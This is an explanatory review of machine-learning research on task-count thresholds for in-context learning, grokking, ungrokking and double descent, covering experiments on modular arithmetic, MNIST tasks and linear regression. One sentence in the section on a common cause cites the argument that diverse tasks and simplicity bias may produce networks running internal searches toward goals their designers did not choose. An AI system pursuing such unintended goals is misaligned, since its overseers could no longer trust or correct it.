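# Task-Count Thresholds, Grokking and Double Descent: Do They Share a Mechanism?

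## Tasks, examples and training time

Generalization is a trained model's ability to give correct answers on inputs absent from its training data. A large neural network can often fit its training data without generalizing, because it has room to store the data outright. Researchers have reported several conditions under which networks shift from storing data to generalizing. A network trained on enough distinct tasks starts to solve new ones, and the task-count threshold is the number of tasks at which this begins. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but starts to answer other examples correctly only much later. In double descent, test error falls, rises near the point where a model can just fit its training data, and then falls again. Several groups have looked for a common cause because the three phenomena resemble each other. "Memorize" and "training time" mean different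 things in different experiments, so comparisons need to define these terms carefully.

### Training and testing

A neural network computes its output from its input using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In each training step, an optimization algorithm runs the network on a batch of examples, measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The error on the training data is called the training loss, and t is the number of training steps.

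When the answer comes from a fixed list, the usual loss is cross-entropy. The network gives every possible answer a score, or logit, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability of the correct answer. A network that ranks the correct answer first on every training example can still lower this loss by making its scores more extreme. Training therefore keeps changing the weights after training accuracy reaches 100 percent, which is when grokking happens.

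Weight decay adds a penalty on the size of the weights:

total loss = cross-entropy + (λ/2) × ‖θ‖²

Here θ is the list of all the weights, ‖θ‖ is its length as a vector, and λ is a constant that the experimenter sets. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) points out that the two terms oppose each other because larger weights give more extreme scores but also a larger penalty. If a network has two ways of producing the same scores, weight decay favors the one that needs smaller weights.

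Experimenters measure generalization by testing the network on held-out examples, which are kept out of training. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), which first reported the phenomenon, used tables of arithmetic operations such as division mod 97. The network received some cells of the table and had to fill in the rest, an exercise the paper compares to Sudoku. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no prior information about which numbers are large, small or adjacent.

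A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed a small network that adds two numbers mod 113 and found a circuit that does the addition. It turns each number into rotations around a circle, at a few frequencies, and combines the rotations to get the sum. Deleting the frequencies that the circuit uses reduced performance to chance, while deleting the other 95 percent slightly improved it. One network can contain several circuits for the same task, such as one that memorizes and one that generalizes.

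In-context learning is working out a task from examples in the input, with no change to the network's weights. Most experiments on it use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer processes a sequence and can use everything earlier in it, called the context, to predict the next item. L is the length of the context, counted here in examples. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) gives a usable test of whether a network has a learning algorithm: its predictions must improve as the context supplies more examples.

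### A family of 841 tasks

He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, built a setting in which tasks and examples are both limited in number, so that an experimenter can hold out either. Every task has the form

z = ax + by mod 29,

where "mod 29" means the remainder after division by 29 and all the numbers run from 0 to 28. A task is a pair (a, b). An example is a pair (x, y), together with its answer z. There are 29 × 29 = 841 tasks and, likewise, 841 examples of each. The network receives a sequence of up to 32 triples (x, y, z), all from one task, and has to predict each z from what precedes it. It never receives a or b.

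In the task (3, 5), the example (4, 2) has the answer 12 + 10 = 22, and the example (10, 7) gives 30 + 35 = 65, which is 7 mod 29. These two triples are enough to recover the rule, because (3, 5) is the only pair that fits both. The query (14, 9) can also be answered without working out a and b. It is the sum of the two earlier inputs, so its answer is the sum of their answers, 22 + 7 = 29, which is 0 mod 29. He and colleagues found signs that their four-layer networks combine examples in this way, using multiples of the inputs as well as plain sums. A single triple is not enough, because 29 of the 841 tasks fit (4, 2, 22) and each gives a different answer for (14, 9).

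Holding out examples means choosing n of the 841 pairs (x, y) for training and blanking the other cells in every task's table. Holding out tasks means choosing M of the 841 pairs (a, b) for training and leaving out the other tasks' tables entirely. He and colleagues write M as n_i.d. and give n as a share α of the 841 pairs. Together, the two splits produce four test conditions. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (Qchohi and Rossi, 2026) reuses the setting and labels the conditions ID and OOD, for tasks inside and outside the training distribution. The last column of the table uses one configuration that He and colleagues trained, with M = 256 and n at 60 percent of the pairs, or about 505.

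| Test condition | Label in Qchohi and Rossi | What success shows | Share of all task–example combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen tasks, seen examples | ID Train | The network fits its training data | 18% |
| Seen tasks, new examples | ID Val | It applies the rules of its training tasks to new inputs | 12% |
| New tasks, seen examples | OOD Train | It works out unfamiliar rules, at least on familiar inputs | 42% |
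| New tasks, new examples | OOD Val | It works out unfamiliar rules and applies them to new inputs | 28% |

He and colleagues varied M and n in a six-layer network and found four patterns, counting 75 percent accuracy as success. Some networks succeeded only on seen examples of seen tasks. A second group also succeeded on new examples of seen tasks, and a third succeeded on seen examples of both seen and new tasks. The last group succeeded in all four conditions. So a network can handle new examples without being able to handle new tasks, and vice versa.

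Most other experiments cover only part of this table. The grokking experiments of Power and colleagues and of Nanda and colleagues train each network on a single operation, so M = 1 and there are no new tasks to test. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023), a task is a hidden list of coefficients, and the inputs are random real numbers drawn afresh for every sequence. No example repeats, so the experiments cover only the two conditions with new examples. A result from one kind of experiment is therefore weak evidence on its own about the other.

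### Two meanings of "memorizing"

When a network trained on a single task memorizes, it stores answers, in effect as a list that pairs (4, 2) with 22 and (10, 7) with 7. The list has no entry for a held-out pair, so the network fails as soon as it is tested on new examples.

With many tasks, memorizing usually means storing whole rules. The network encodes the M training pairs (a, b), uses the context to find which pair applies, and computes the answer from it. This works on examples that never occurred in training. The network that He and colleagues studied did well on held-out pairs (x, y) once it had matched the sequence to a stored task. The method fails only when the sequence comes from a task outside the stored set. Kirsch and colleagues call this behavior task identification and keep "task memorization" for networks whose predictions do not improve with more context. By their test,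 a network that stores rules does learn in context, but only for the tasks it has stored. When Raventós and colleagues write that in-context learning "emerges" at some number of tasks, they mean the ability to learn new ones.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, make the distinction exact with two idealized predictors. Both weigh every candidate task by how well it fits the context and average the candidates' predictions:

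P(z | context, x, y) = Σ P(task | context) × P(z | task, x, y)

The memorizing predictor sums over only the M training tasks. The generalizing predictor sums over the whole population those tasks were drawn from, which is all 841 tasks in the mod 29 family. For continuous tasks such as regression, an integral replaces the sum. Researchers can compute the distance between a trained network's outputs and each predictor's to see which predictor the network resembles more, without examining the network's internals.

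A network that stores its training tasks can identify one of them from fewer examples. Suppose a network has stored 16 tasks chosen at random and receives a single triple, (4, 2, 22), from one of them. Each of the other 15 has a 1 in 30 chance of fitting that triple, so about 60 percent of the time none of them fits and the network can already answer (14, 9). The generalizing predictor still has 29 tasks that fit and can only guess. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) makes the same point about networks that predict random sequences: identifying a stored rule takes a shorter context than estimating the rule from scratch, but requires encoding every rule in the weights. A network that generalizes to new tasks is therefore somewhat less accurate on its training tasks than one that stores them. The task-count threshold is puzzling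 because a network can settle on the generalizing solution even though storing the tasks gives a lower training loss. Grokking poses a different puzzle, because the memorizing and generalizing solutions both fit the training examples.

### What experimenters vary

Four quantities matter most: the number of tasks (M), the number of examples (n), training time (t) and model size. The task-count threshold is the transition reported as M varies. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) gives a mathematical treatment of a small system in which test loss rises during training with 10 tasks but falls steadily with 100. For n, Varma and colleagues propose a critical dataset size, n_crit, at which memorizing and generalizing circuits are equally efficient, meaning they produce equally large scores for a given size of weights. They expect grokking only when n is well above n_crit, and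 not when it is well below.

In grokking, a memorizing network becomes a generalizing one as training time t increases. Wurgaft and colleagues found the reverse at intermediate task counts M, in networks that first resemble the generalizing predictor and later drift to the memorizing one, a pattern called transient generalization. Double descent is best known as an effect of model size, but *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) also describes it over training time. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes it over the number of examples n, where adding examples can make a model worse over some range.

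These quantities are hard to vary one at a time. Nanda and colleagues trained on the same 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs at every step, so a larger t meant more passes over identical data. Raventós and colleagues used new sequences at each step, so a larger t meant more data. Their standard run of 500,000 steps, with 256 sequences per step, used 128 million sequences. That is 125,000 sequences per task with 1,024 tasks, but only about 3,900 with 32,768 tasks. Raising M at fixed t therefore also reduces the training on each task, and a network that fails to memorize may have had too little training per task. Raventós and colleagues checked for this by adding sequences while holding M constant.

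### One cause or several

An obvious candidate for a single cause of all these transitions is a simplicity bias, a tendency of training to prefer solutions with a shorter description or smaller weights. In the mod 29 family, a number from 0 to 28 takes about 4.9 bits to write down, so storing 505 answers to one task takes roughly 2,450 bits, and storing 256 tasks, at two numbers each, takes roughly 2,490. Storage grows in proportion to the number of examples n in the first case and the number of tasks M in the second, whereas a procedure for solving such equations stays the same length. If training penalizes length, it should eventually favor the procedure over memorizing in both cases. Real networks do not store numbers this tidily, so the arithmetic predicts a crossover but not where it falls. The cause matters to safety researchers because a network that solves new tasks in context has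 learned a learning procedure of its own. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that diverse tasks and a simplicity bias also favor networks that run their own internal search, possibly toward goals their designers did not choose.

Proposals for a common cause usually cover two or three of the phenomena. Davies (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, attributes both to differences in how fast a network learns different patterns. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) proposes competition between circuits as the cause. Wurgaft and colleagues explain the effects of M and t on in-context learning by a tradeoff between loss and complexity, but do not address double descent. Even task-count thresholds may not all have the same cause. Gibson and colleagues found evidence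 of two separate boundaries in M, and attribute one to a race between circuits during training and the other to a limit on what the network can represent.

The effects of training time are hard to explain with a single mechanism. More training steps move a grokking network toward generalization, but He and colleagues found that a six-layer network at M = 256 learned to solve new tasks and then lost that ability in the same run. A shared explanation would have to account for both outcomes and predict which one occurs for a given M, n and model size.

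## What happens as the number of training tasks grows

The first reports of a task-count threshold came from experiments on image classification in 2022 and on linear regression in 2023. In both, researchers trained transformers on M tasks, raised M in steps, and tested the networks on tasks outside the training set. Later experiments tracked networks during training and found transient generalization in similar settings.

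### The first reports

Kirsch and colleagues trained networks on up to 2^25 tasks (about 34 million), all made from the MNIST images of handwritten digits. For each task, they multiplied the pixels of every image by a random matrix and shuffled the ten labels, so a seven might be labeled 3 in one task and 0 in another. The network received a sequence of 100 images and had to predict each label from the labeled images before it.

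The networks' behavior changed twice as the number of training tasks, M, grew. With few tasks, a network did not improve as it saw more examples. With more tasks, it improved, but only on the tasks it had trained on. From about 2^13 (8,192) tasks, it also improved on new tasks, even those that used a different set of images. After seeing 99 examples, a network trained on digits was correct on 74 percent of new digits and 62 percent of the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST, where guessing gives 10 percent. An ordinary network that received one image at a time never learned to solve new tasks.

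Kirsch and colleagues trained a narrower transformer from 32 random starts at each of several task counts. The final training losses formed two distinct clusters, one for networks that memorized and one for networks that generalized. Runs first generalized at about 6,000 tasks, and all of them did at larger task counts. This threshold depends on the setup, since networks in another set of runs still memorized at 16,384 tasks. The change was also much smoother on Fashion-MNIST.

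The generalizing runs near the boundary had a lower training loss than the memorizing ones. A network of fixed size stored the tasks less and less well as M grew, so the switch to generalizing is not surprising in itself. The experiment doesn't show how low the loss would have been with perfect storage, but in linear regression this can be calculated exactly.

### Two reference predictors

In the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, a task is a vector w of eight numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). An example pairs a random input vector x with an output y = w·x + noise, where the noise has variance σ² = 0.25. The experimenters draw M task vectors before training, and each training sequence uses one of them. The network sees up to L = 16 examples and predicts each y from the examples before it.

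The memorizing and generalizing predictors both have simple formulas here. Each estimates w from the context and multiplies the estimate by the new input. The memorizing one has the name dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

The sum over i runs over the M stored tasks, and the sum over j runs over the examples in the context. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression:

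ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here the rows of X are the inputs in the context, y is the list of their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression is ordinary least squares with the coefficients pulled toward zero. The formula does not contain the training tasks.

A one-dimensional example shows how the dMMSE and ridge estimates differ. Suppose the stored tasks are w = +1 and w = −1, the noise variance is 1, and the context holds one example, x = 1 and y = 0.5. The error is 0.5 for the task +1, so its weight is proportional to exp(−0.125) = 0.88. The error is 1.5 for the task −1, so its weight is proportional to exp(−1.125) = 0.32. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so the dMMSE estimate is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. The ridge estimate is xy / (x² + σ²) = 0.5 / 2 = 0.25.

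If the same example comes up four times, dMMSE moves to 0.96 and ridge to 0.40. If the sequence came from the task +1, dMMSE approaches the right answer much faster than ridge does. If it came from a new task with w = 0.5, dMMSE puts increasing weight on a wrong answer, while ridge approaches 0.5.

dMMSE has the smallest expected squared error on the training tasks. The estimate that minimizes expected squared error is the average of the possible answers, weighted by their probability given the context. In training, the only possible tasks are the M stored ones, all equally likely before the context is seen, so this average is exactly the dMMSE formula. In the one-dimensional case with a single example at x = 1, the expected squared error of the estimated w on the two stored tasks is about 0.45 for dMMSE and 0.50 for ridge. Ridge does better on new tasks drawn from a standard normal distribution,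 where its error is 0.50 and that of dMMSE is 0.56.

As M grows, the stored tasks cover the bell curve they were drawn from more densely, and the dMMSE estimate approaches the ridge estimate. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, point out that the two estimates still differ at every finite M, so a network can always lower its training loss by specializing in its M tasks. This makes it puzzling that a network would behave like ridge regression at any finite M.

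### Where the regression threshold lies

Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on different numbers of tasks, up to 2^20. Up to about 2^6 tasks, its error closely matched dMMSE's, and it did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it gradually moved closer to ridge regression, doing better than dMMSE on new tasks but slightly worse on its training tasks.

This drift is gradual, so the error curves alone do not show a threshold. The experimenters found one with their check for too little training per task, in which they add sequences while holding M constant. At the lower task counts, the extra data moved networks toward dMMSE, and between 2^10 and 2^14 tasks it made them less like ridge. The effect reversed between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks, after which extra data made networks more like ridge on both training tasks and new tasks. The threshold is therefore about 2^14.5, or 23,000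 tasks. It was the same whether the experimenters doubled the number of sequences in each training step or the number of steps.

So the departure from dMMSE at 64 tasks and the threshold at 23,000 are different changes in behavior. A network trained on 1,024 tasks already beats dMMSE on new tasks but loses some of that advantage with further training, while further training helps above 23,000 tasks.

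Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network was simply storing its tasks imprecisely. They replaced each stored task in the dMMSE formula with a small cloud of similar tasks and chose the cloud's width to give the best results on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred version of dMMSE. The original dMMSE had not become equivalent to ridge by then either, since at 2^15 tasks it was still clearly worse than ridge on new tasks.

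It is less certain whether the reversal marks a sharp transition. Raventós and colleagues expect the change from dMMSE to ridge to become abrupt with unlimited data per task, but they are extrapolating from runs in which the data grew fourfold. A smaller network gives some support, since its threshold stayed near 2^11.5 when the data grew eightfold. All of these runs were finite, and in each the learning rate (the size of the weight changes) shrank to zero by the end, which would slow any late move to dMMSE.

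The threshold rises roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions. It was about 2^14, 2^15 and 2^16 tasks for vectors of 8, 16 and 32 numbers. By contrast, covering the space of possible tasks with stored ones would take a number of tasks that grows exponentially with the dimension. Weight decay lowered the threshold, though the networks also became less accurate.

### Generalization that fades

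Most of these measurements describe networks at the end of training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) measured networks during training, and trained them for much longer than earlier work had. They used 1,600 handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset, with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence held eight labeled drawings and a ninth to label, and three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth. Each character kept its label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label of a matching drawing or recall it from its weights.

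To tell these apart, the experimenters built test sequences in which two characters were randomly labeled 0 and 1, so that only copying could work. Over runs of up to 50 million steps, accuracy on this test rose to a peak and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier experiment with the same settings stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak, so it did not show the decline.

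The number of characters had a similar effect to M. With more characters, the peak was higher and the decline slower. The number of characters is not a task count in the sense used here, since the fixed labeling is a single task and each random relabeling in the test is a new one, but like M it determines how much a network has to store. Singh and colleagues also compared two training sets of 256,000 drawings each. The set with 12,800 characters and 20 drawings of each preserved copying better than the set with 1,600 characters and 160 drawings of each.

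With moderate weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, copying no longer faded during the runs, but recall from the weights did. With too large a penalty, copying faded again and recall never developed. Applying the penalty to the layers that process each position separately, or to those that process the images, reduced the decline in copying. Applying it only to the attention layers, which move information between positions in the sequence, did not stop the decline. Singh and colleagues conclude that copying needs smaller weights than recall does, and suspect that the two circuits compete for capacity in the network.

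They call the decline the opposite of grokking, but weight decay favors the general solution in both cases. It may not be able to create a general solution in every network that has memorized, however. Kirsch and colleagues failed to induce grokking in networks trained on too few tasks to generalize, with weight decay coefficients as high as 1.0.

The same decline occurs in linear regression, where the two reference predictors make it easier to follow. Raventós and colleagues found that, below the threshold, their smaller network first moved toward ridge and then away from it. The turning point came later with more tasks, at a step roughly proportional to M^0.47, so four times as many tasks nearly doubled the time. Above about 2^10 tasks, the network no longer followed this pattern and was still approaching ridge when training ended at 2 million steps. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian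 Prism* (2023) describes this decline as forgetting. The effect appeared at every learning rate compared and grew stronger with input dimension.

Carroll and colleagues studied this "transient ridge" behavior by training two-layer transformers for 150,000 steps without weight decay, at values of M from 1 to 2^15 and with an unlimited supply of tasks. All the networks started from the same weights, and each larger set of tasks contained the smaller ones, so the runs differed as little as possible apart from M. The table gives the step at which each network did best on new tasks and the predictor it resembled when training stopped.

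| Tasks (M) | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | Behavior at step 150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | dMMSE |
| 32 | 3,180 | dMMSE |
| 64 | 9,200 | dMMSE |
| 128 | 14,700 | dMMSE |
| 256 | 29,700 | In between |
| 362 | 28,300 | Ridge |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | Ridge |
| 32,768 | 150,000 | Ridge |

With very few tasks, a network went almost straight to dMMSE. With 16 to 128 tasks, its loss on new tasks fell toward the ridge level and then rose to the dMMSE level. With 182 and 256 tasks, the loss rose only part of the way, and both networks were still improving very slowly on their training tasks when the runs ended. With 362 or more tasks, networks approached ridge and stayed there.

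The detour also appeared in the networks' answers on a training task that all the runs shared. Carroll and colleagues reduced these answers to the two directions in which they varied most and plotted each network's path. As M rose toward the threshold, the paths to dMMSE bent further toward ridge. Such plots can show bends even for random drift, and the two directions account for only 27.5 percent of the variation. Carroll and colleagues trust the pattern because the bends coincide with the turning points in the loss.

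The threshold here is 64 times lower than the 23,000 tasks of the earlier experiment, although both experiments used vectors of eight numbers and a similar amount of data. The noise and learning rates differed, and one network had two wide layers while the other had eight narrow ones. The two groups also defined the threshold differently. Carroll and colleagues classified networks by their behavior at the end of runs of one length, while Raventós and colleagues looked at which direction more data would move them. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the network, the amount of training and the test used to define it.

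Why the decline stops at larger M is an open question. Carroll and colleagues explain the detour by a changing balance between loss and complexity, which implies that every network should leave ridge for dMMSE given enough training. They consider limited capacity, too little training and a loss of flexibility late in training as possible reasons why some do not, but do not settle on one.

### The spread of the tasks

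In all the regression experiments so far, the training and test tasks came from the same bell curve, so raising M added more tasks from the same region. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied the region instead. Their tasks were ten-dimensional vectors of length 1, which lie on the surface of a sphere. They trained only on tasks within an angle φ of a fixed direction, like the part of a globe within a certain distance of the North Pole. At φ = 180°, the training region is the whole sphere.

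The experimenters drew a new task for every training sequence, so the networks never ran short of distinct tasks. Below about 120°, the networks still did well only inside the training region or close to it. Above 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, even on tasks pointing nearly opposite the region's center. With noisy outputs, the change came at about 135°. The best predictor for the training tasks gives no weight to tasks outside the region, so these networks also generalized by departing from the solution with the lowest training loss.

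In ten dimensions, a 120° region covers about 94 percent of the sphere, so the networks had to generalize only to the small, distant remainder. In three dimensions it covers 75 percent, and the change still came near 120°, so the angle seems to matter more than the share of the sphere. The change also came at the same angle in networks with two, three and ten layers.

To see how the two kinds of diversity interact, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks on between 4 and 2,048 fixed tasks at 12 angles. Networks trained on too few tasks failed on all new ones. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow region solved new tasks from that region but not from the far side of the sphere. Only networks trained on many tasks from a wide region solved both, and the number of tasks they needed depended on how widely the tasks were spread. Predicting whether a network will solve a new task therefore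 requires knowing both M and how far that task lies from the training set.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that the number of tasks is the wrong quantity to measure. They studied kernel regression, a simpler method that compares inputs by a fixed formula and learns no internal features. With 16 training tasks, its error on new tasks fell and then rose as the number of training sequences grew, as it does in transformers. The experiments used up to 50,000 sequences, and the curves beyond that, up to 10^12, come from theory.

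In Turnbull and Simon's account, the important factor is how closely the training tasks resemble a bell curve. They tested this on transformers by changing the set of tasks while keeping M the same. When they removed statistical features beyond the mean and the covariance (how much the tasks vary in each direction, and how the directions vary together), the networks took substantially longer to memorize. The tasks +1 and −1 from the one-dimensional case show why this could happen. Their mean is 0 and their variance is 1, as for a standard normal distribution, so a predictor that used only those two numbers would give the ridge estimate of 0.25. Reaching the dMMSE estimate of 0.46 requires finer detail about the tasks.

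## Grokking and the critical amount of data

In grokking, memorizing and generalizing solutions can fit the training examples equally well, so something other than the fit must determine which one the network ends up with. The best-tested proposal is that weight decay favors the solution with smaller weights. A memorizing solution needs larger weights for every example it stores, so above the critical dataset size, n_crit, it needs larger weights than a generalizing one. Experiments have confirmed several consequences of this proposal, but networks sometimes grok without weight decay.

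### The original experiments

In the most striking run Power and colleagues reported, a transformer with two layers and about 400,000 weights learned division mod 97 from half the cells in its table. It answered nearly all the training cells correctly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed close to chance until about step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to catch up. The loss on these held-out cells rose between step 100 and step 100,000, then fell.

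The length of the delay depends on n, and the delay is long when the data are only just sufficient for the network to generalize. Power and colleagues measured this on a table of 14,400 cells, each combining two permutations of five objects. When they trained on 25 to 30 percent of the table, removing another 1 percent of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent. The networks always fitted the training cells within 1,000 to 10,000 steps, and they still reached 100 percent accuracy eventually. With larger shares of the table, accuracy on the training and held-out cells rose almost together.

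For some tables, no amount of data was enough. With x³ + xy² + y mod 97, networks memorized up to 95 percent of the cells and still failed on the rest when training ended.

### Three phases inside the network

Nanda and colleagues used the circuit they had found for addition mod 113 to examine what happens inside a network during the delay. The circuit gives each possible answer c the score

Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

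where k runs over five whole numbers, the circuit's frequencies. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. For a wrong answer, the cosines take different values and partly cancel, so the total is lower.

Once they knew the five frequencies, they measured how much the network relied on them at each point in training. For the "restricted loss," they kept only these frequencies in the network's outputs and measured the error. For the "excluded loss," they removed only these frequencies and measured the error on the training pairs. A network that has only memorized the training pairs keeps a low excluded loss, because its stored answers do not depend on a handful of frequencies.

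The two measures divide training into three phases. During memorization, up to step 1,400, the training loss and the excluded loss fall together, so the network is fitting its examples without the addition circuit. During circuit formation, from step 1,400 to step 9,400, the excluded loss rises, which means the network increasingly uses the circuit even for pairs it has memorized. The restricted loss starts to fall and the weights shrink, while the ordinary training and test losses barely change. During cleanup, from step 9,400 to step 14,000, the weights shrink sharply and the test loss suddenly drops.

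Test accuracy stays low during circuit formation because the memorizing part of the network still produces wrong answers for held-out pairs. It rises once weight decay has removed that part. The jump in accuracy follows thousands of steps of gradual change in the weights, which is evidence against an early proposal that a network moves randomly among solutions that fit its data until it reaches one that generalizes.

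All five networks with this design finished memorizing by about step 1,400, but the later phases varied in length. Nanda and colleagues also found that the delay requires repeated data. A network learning to add five-digit numbers grokked when it had only 700 examples, but when it received new examples at every step, its training and test losses fell together.

### Why memorizing costs more as n grows

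These measurements show how a network changes from one solution to the other, but not why it changes when the first solution already fits the training data. Varma and colleagues propose that three conditions together produce grokking. The network must be able to fit its training data with either a memorizing circuit or a generalizing one. The generalizing circuit must be more efficient, producing the same scores with smaller weights, and it must be slower to learn. Davies had proposed similar conditions in the model that links grokking to double descent.

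After a network has fitted its training data, the cross-entropy loss still pushes its weights up while weight decay pushes them down, and training settles where the two balance. If two circuits give the right answers, training can strengthen one and weaken the other without changing the network's outputs on the training data. This lowers the total loss whenever the strengthened circuit is more efficient.

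When one example is added to the training set, a generalizing circuit already gets it right and can keep its weights, but a memorizing circuit usually gets it wrong and has to change. On average, this change cannot make the circuit more efficient, because if smaller weights could fit all n + 1 examples equally well, training on the first n would already have favored them.

In a simplified case, storing one answer takes one weight of size s, and the generalizing circuit takes k weights of size s however many examples there are. The weight-decay penalty for n examples is then (λ/2)ns² for memorizing and (λ/2)ks² for generalizing. Generalizing has the smaller penalty once n exceeds k, so n_crit = k. The strength of weight decay, λ, multiplies both penalties and so does not affect n_crit. A real network shares weights among its stored answers, so its memorizing penalty may not grow in exact proportion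 to n, but the argument only requires that it grow with n.

The third condition, slower learning, accounts for the delay. Varma and colleagues list why learning is slower as an open problem. Nanda and colleagues suggest that each part of a generalizing circuit is nearly useless until the other parts exist, so each would improve slowly at first and faster as the rest develop.

### A simulation with two circuits

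Varma and colleagues built a minimal simulation with two fixed lookup tables to check whether the three conditions are enough to produce grokking. One table gives the right answer for every example. The other gives the right answer for training examples and a confident wrong answer for test examples. The simulated network multiplies the first table's scores by a strength w_G and the second's by a strength w_M, then adds the results. Training adjusts only these two strengths.

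The experimenters controlled the speed of learning by making each strength the product of two numbers. Training changes each number at a rate proportional to the other, so a small starting value slows the growth of the product. They started the second number at 1 for the memorizing table and 0.005 for the generalizing one. They set the size of the weights a table needs at strength w to w^(1/κ) × P, where κ = 1.2 describes how quickly scores grow with the weights. P, the size needed at a strength of 1, was 2 for the memorizing table and 1 for the generalizing one.

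With these settings, the simulation reproduced grokking. The memorizing table grew first. The generalizing table began to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then replaced it, and the test loss fell late. When the experimenters made the generalizing table less efficient, with P = 4, it never grew and the test loss stayed high. When they gave both tables the same starting values, the test loss fell at the same time as the training loss.

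If κ is below 2, the final mixture with the lowest total loss gives each table a strength proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). With κ = 1.2 the exponent is −3, so halving P makes a table eight times as strong. If κ is 2 or more, the loss is lowest when the more efficient table gets all the strength. A network with two equally efficient circuits could therefore either mix them or settle on one, depending on κ.

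The simulation shows that the three conditions are sufficient, but the experimenters built all three into it. Testing whether real networks meet them requires experiments on trained networks.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

Varma and colleagues ran these experiments on one-layer transformers that learned addition mod 113. To study memorizing alone, they trained networks on random answers, which a network can only memorize. To study generalizing, they trained networks on many correct pairs and kept those in which the addition circuit produced more than 95 percent of the output. They then compared the size of each network's weights with its score for the right answer. The random-answer networks needed larger weights to reach a given score as n rose, while the generalizing networks needed weights of the same size at every n.

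The efficiency of individual networks varied widely with their random initialization, and the most efficient memorizing networks beat some of the generalizing ones. Tests with random answers may also underestimate how efficiently networks can memorize real ones. Because a + b equals b + a, a network memorizing the real table can store one answer for both pairs, which it can't do when the answers are random.

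If efficiency determines which circuit a network uses, a network that has already generalized should go back to memorizing when its training set falls below n_crit. Varma and colleagues call this "ungrokking". To test for it, they trained networks on all 12,769 pairs and then continued training them on small subsets. On the smallest subsets, accuracy on the other pairs fell from 100 percent to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed perfect. The change from full to almost no generalization occurred over a narrow range of subset sizes.

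This is strong evidence for the efficiency account. The experimenters only removed examples, so this is not the forgetting that often occurs when networks learn from new data. The networks also started with a working addition circuit, so they cannot have memorized merely because the circuit was hard to find.

The strength of weight decay barely affected the final accuracy after ungrokking, as the calculation with k weights suggests. Networks also ungrokked on other arithmetic and permutation tables, and for most of these the amount of data at which they ungrokked again did not depend on weight decay.

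Near n_crit, a network might mix the two circuits and settle at an intermediate accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call "semi-grokking." They trained ten networks at each of 20 values of n from 1,500 to 2,050. At least 6 of the 200 clearly ended up semi-grokked, one of them with 83 percent test accuracy. Others stayed at an intermediate accuracy for millions of steps before generalizing fully. One network trained on 1,532 examples rose to about 55 percent at step 8 million, stayed there for 10 million steps, and then reached 100 percent as its weights suddenly shrank.

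Varma and colleagues suggest that this network first found one generalizing circuit and later a more efficient one. They expect that many of the semi-grokked networks would have reached full accuracy with longer training, so the six cases support a stable mixture less strongly than ungrokking supports a critical dataset size. The account allows for either a mixture of circuits or a single circuit winning out, so semi-grokking was possible but not firmly predicted.

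The two experiments imply different values of n_crit. A network trained from a random start reached 70 percent accuracy with about 2,000 examples, while networks that had already generalized kept about 70 percent accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. If n_crit depended only on the task, the two numbers should match. Varma and colleagues therefore call the concept oversimplified, since the starting weights and the course of training also affect which circuits a network learns. Networks that started from the generalizing solution also reached a lower training loss than those that started at random, so training from scratch had missed better solutions.

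### Measuring the critical size

A more direct measure, which doesn't involve efficiency, is the smallest n at which a network generalizes. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe three ranges of n. With too little data, a network only memorizes. Near the critical size, it memorizes first and generalizes later, and with much more data it does both at about the same time. On addition mod 113, their one-layer transformer took about 3,500 steps to generalize from 2,000 pairs, but about 500 when it had many more.

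The table combines their results with those of the other two groups that used the same arithmetic task.

| Training pairs (n) | Share of all pairs | Outcome on held-out pairs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,500 | 8% and 12% | Below 50% accuracy | Zhu and colleagues |
| 1,532 | 12% | 55% after 8 million steps, 100% after 18 million (one run) | Varma and colleagues |
| 2,000 | 16% | 100% after about 3,500 steps | Zhu and colleagues |
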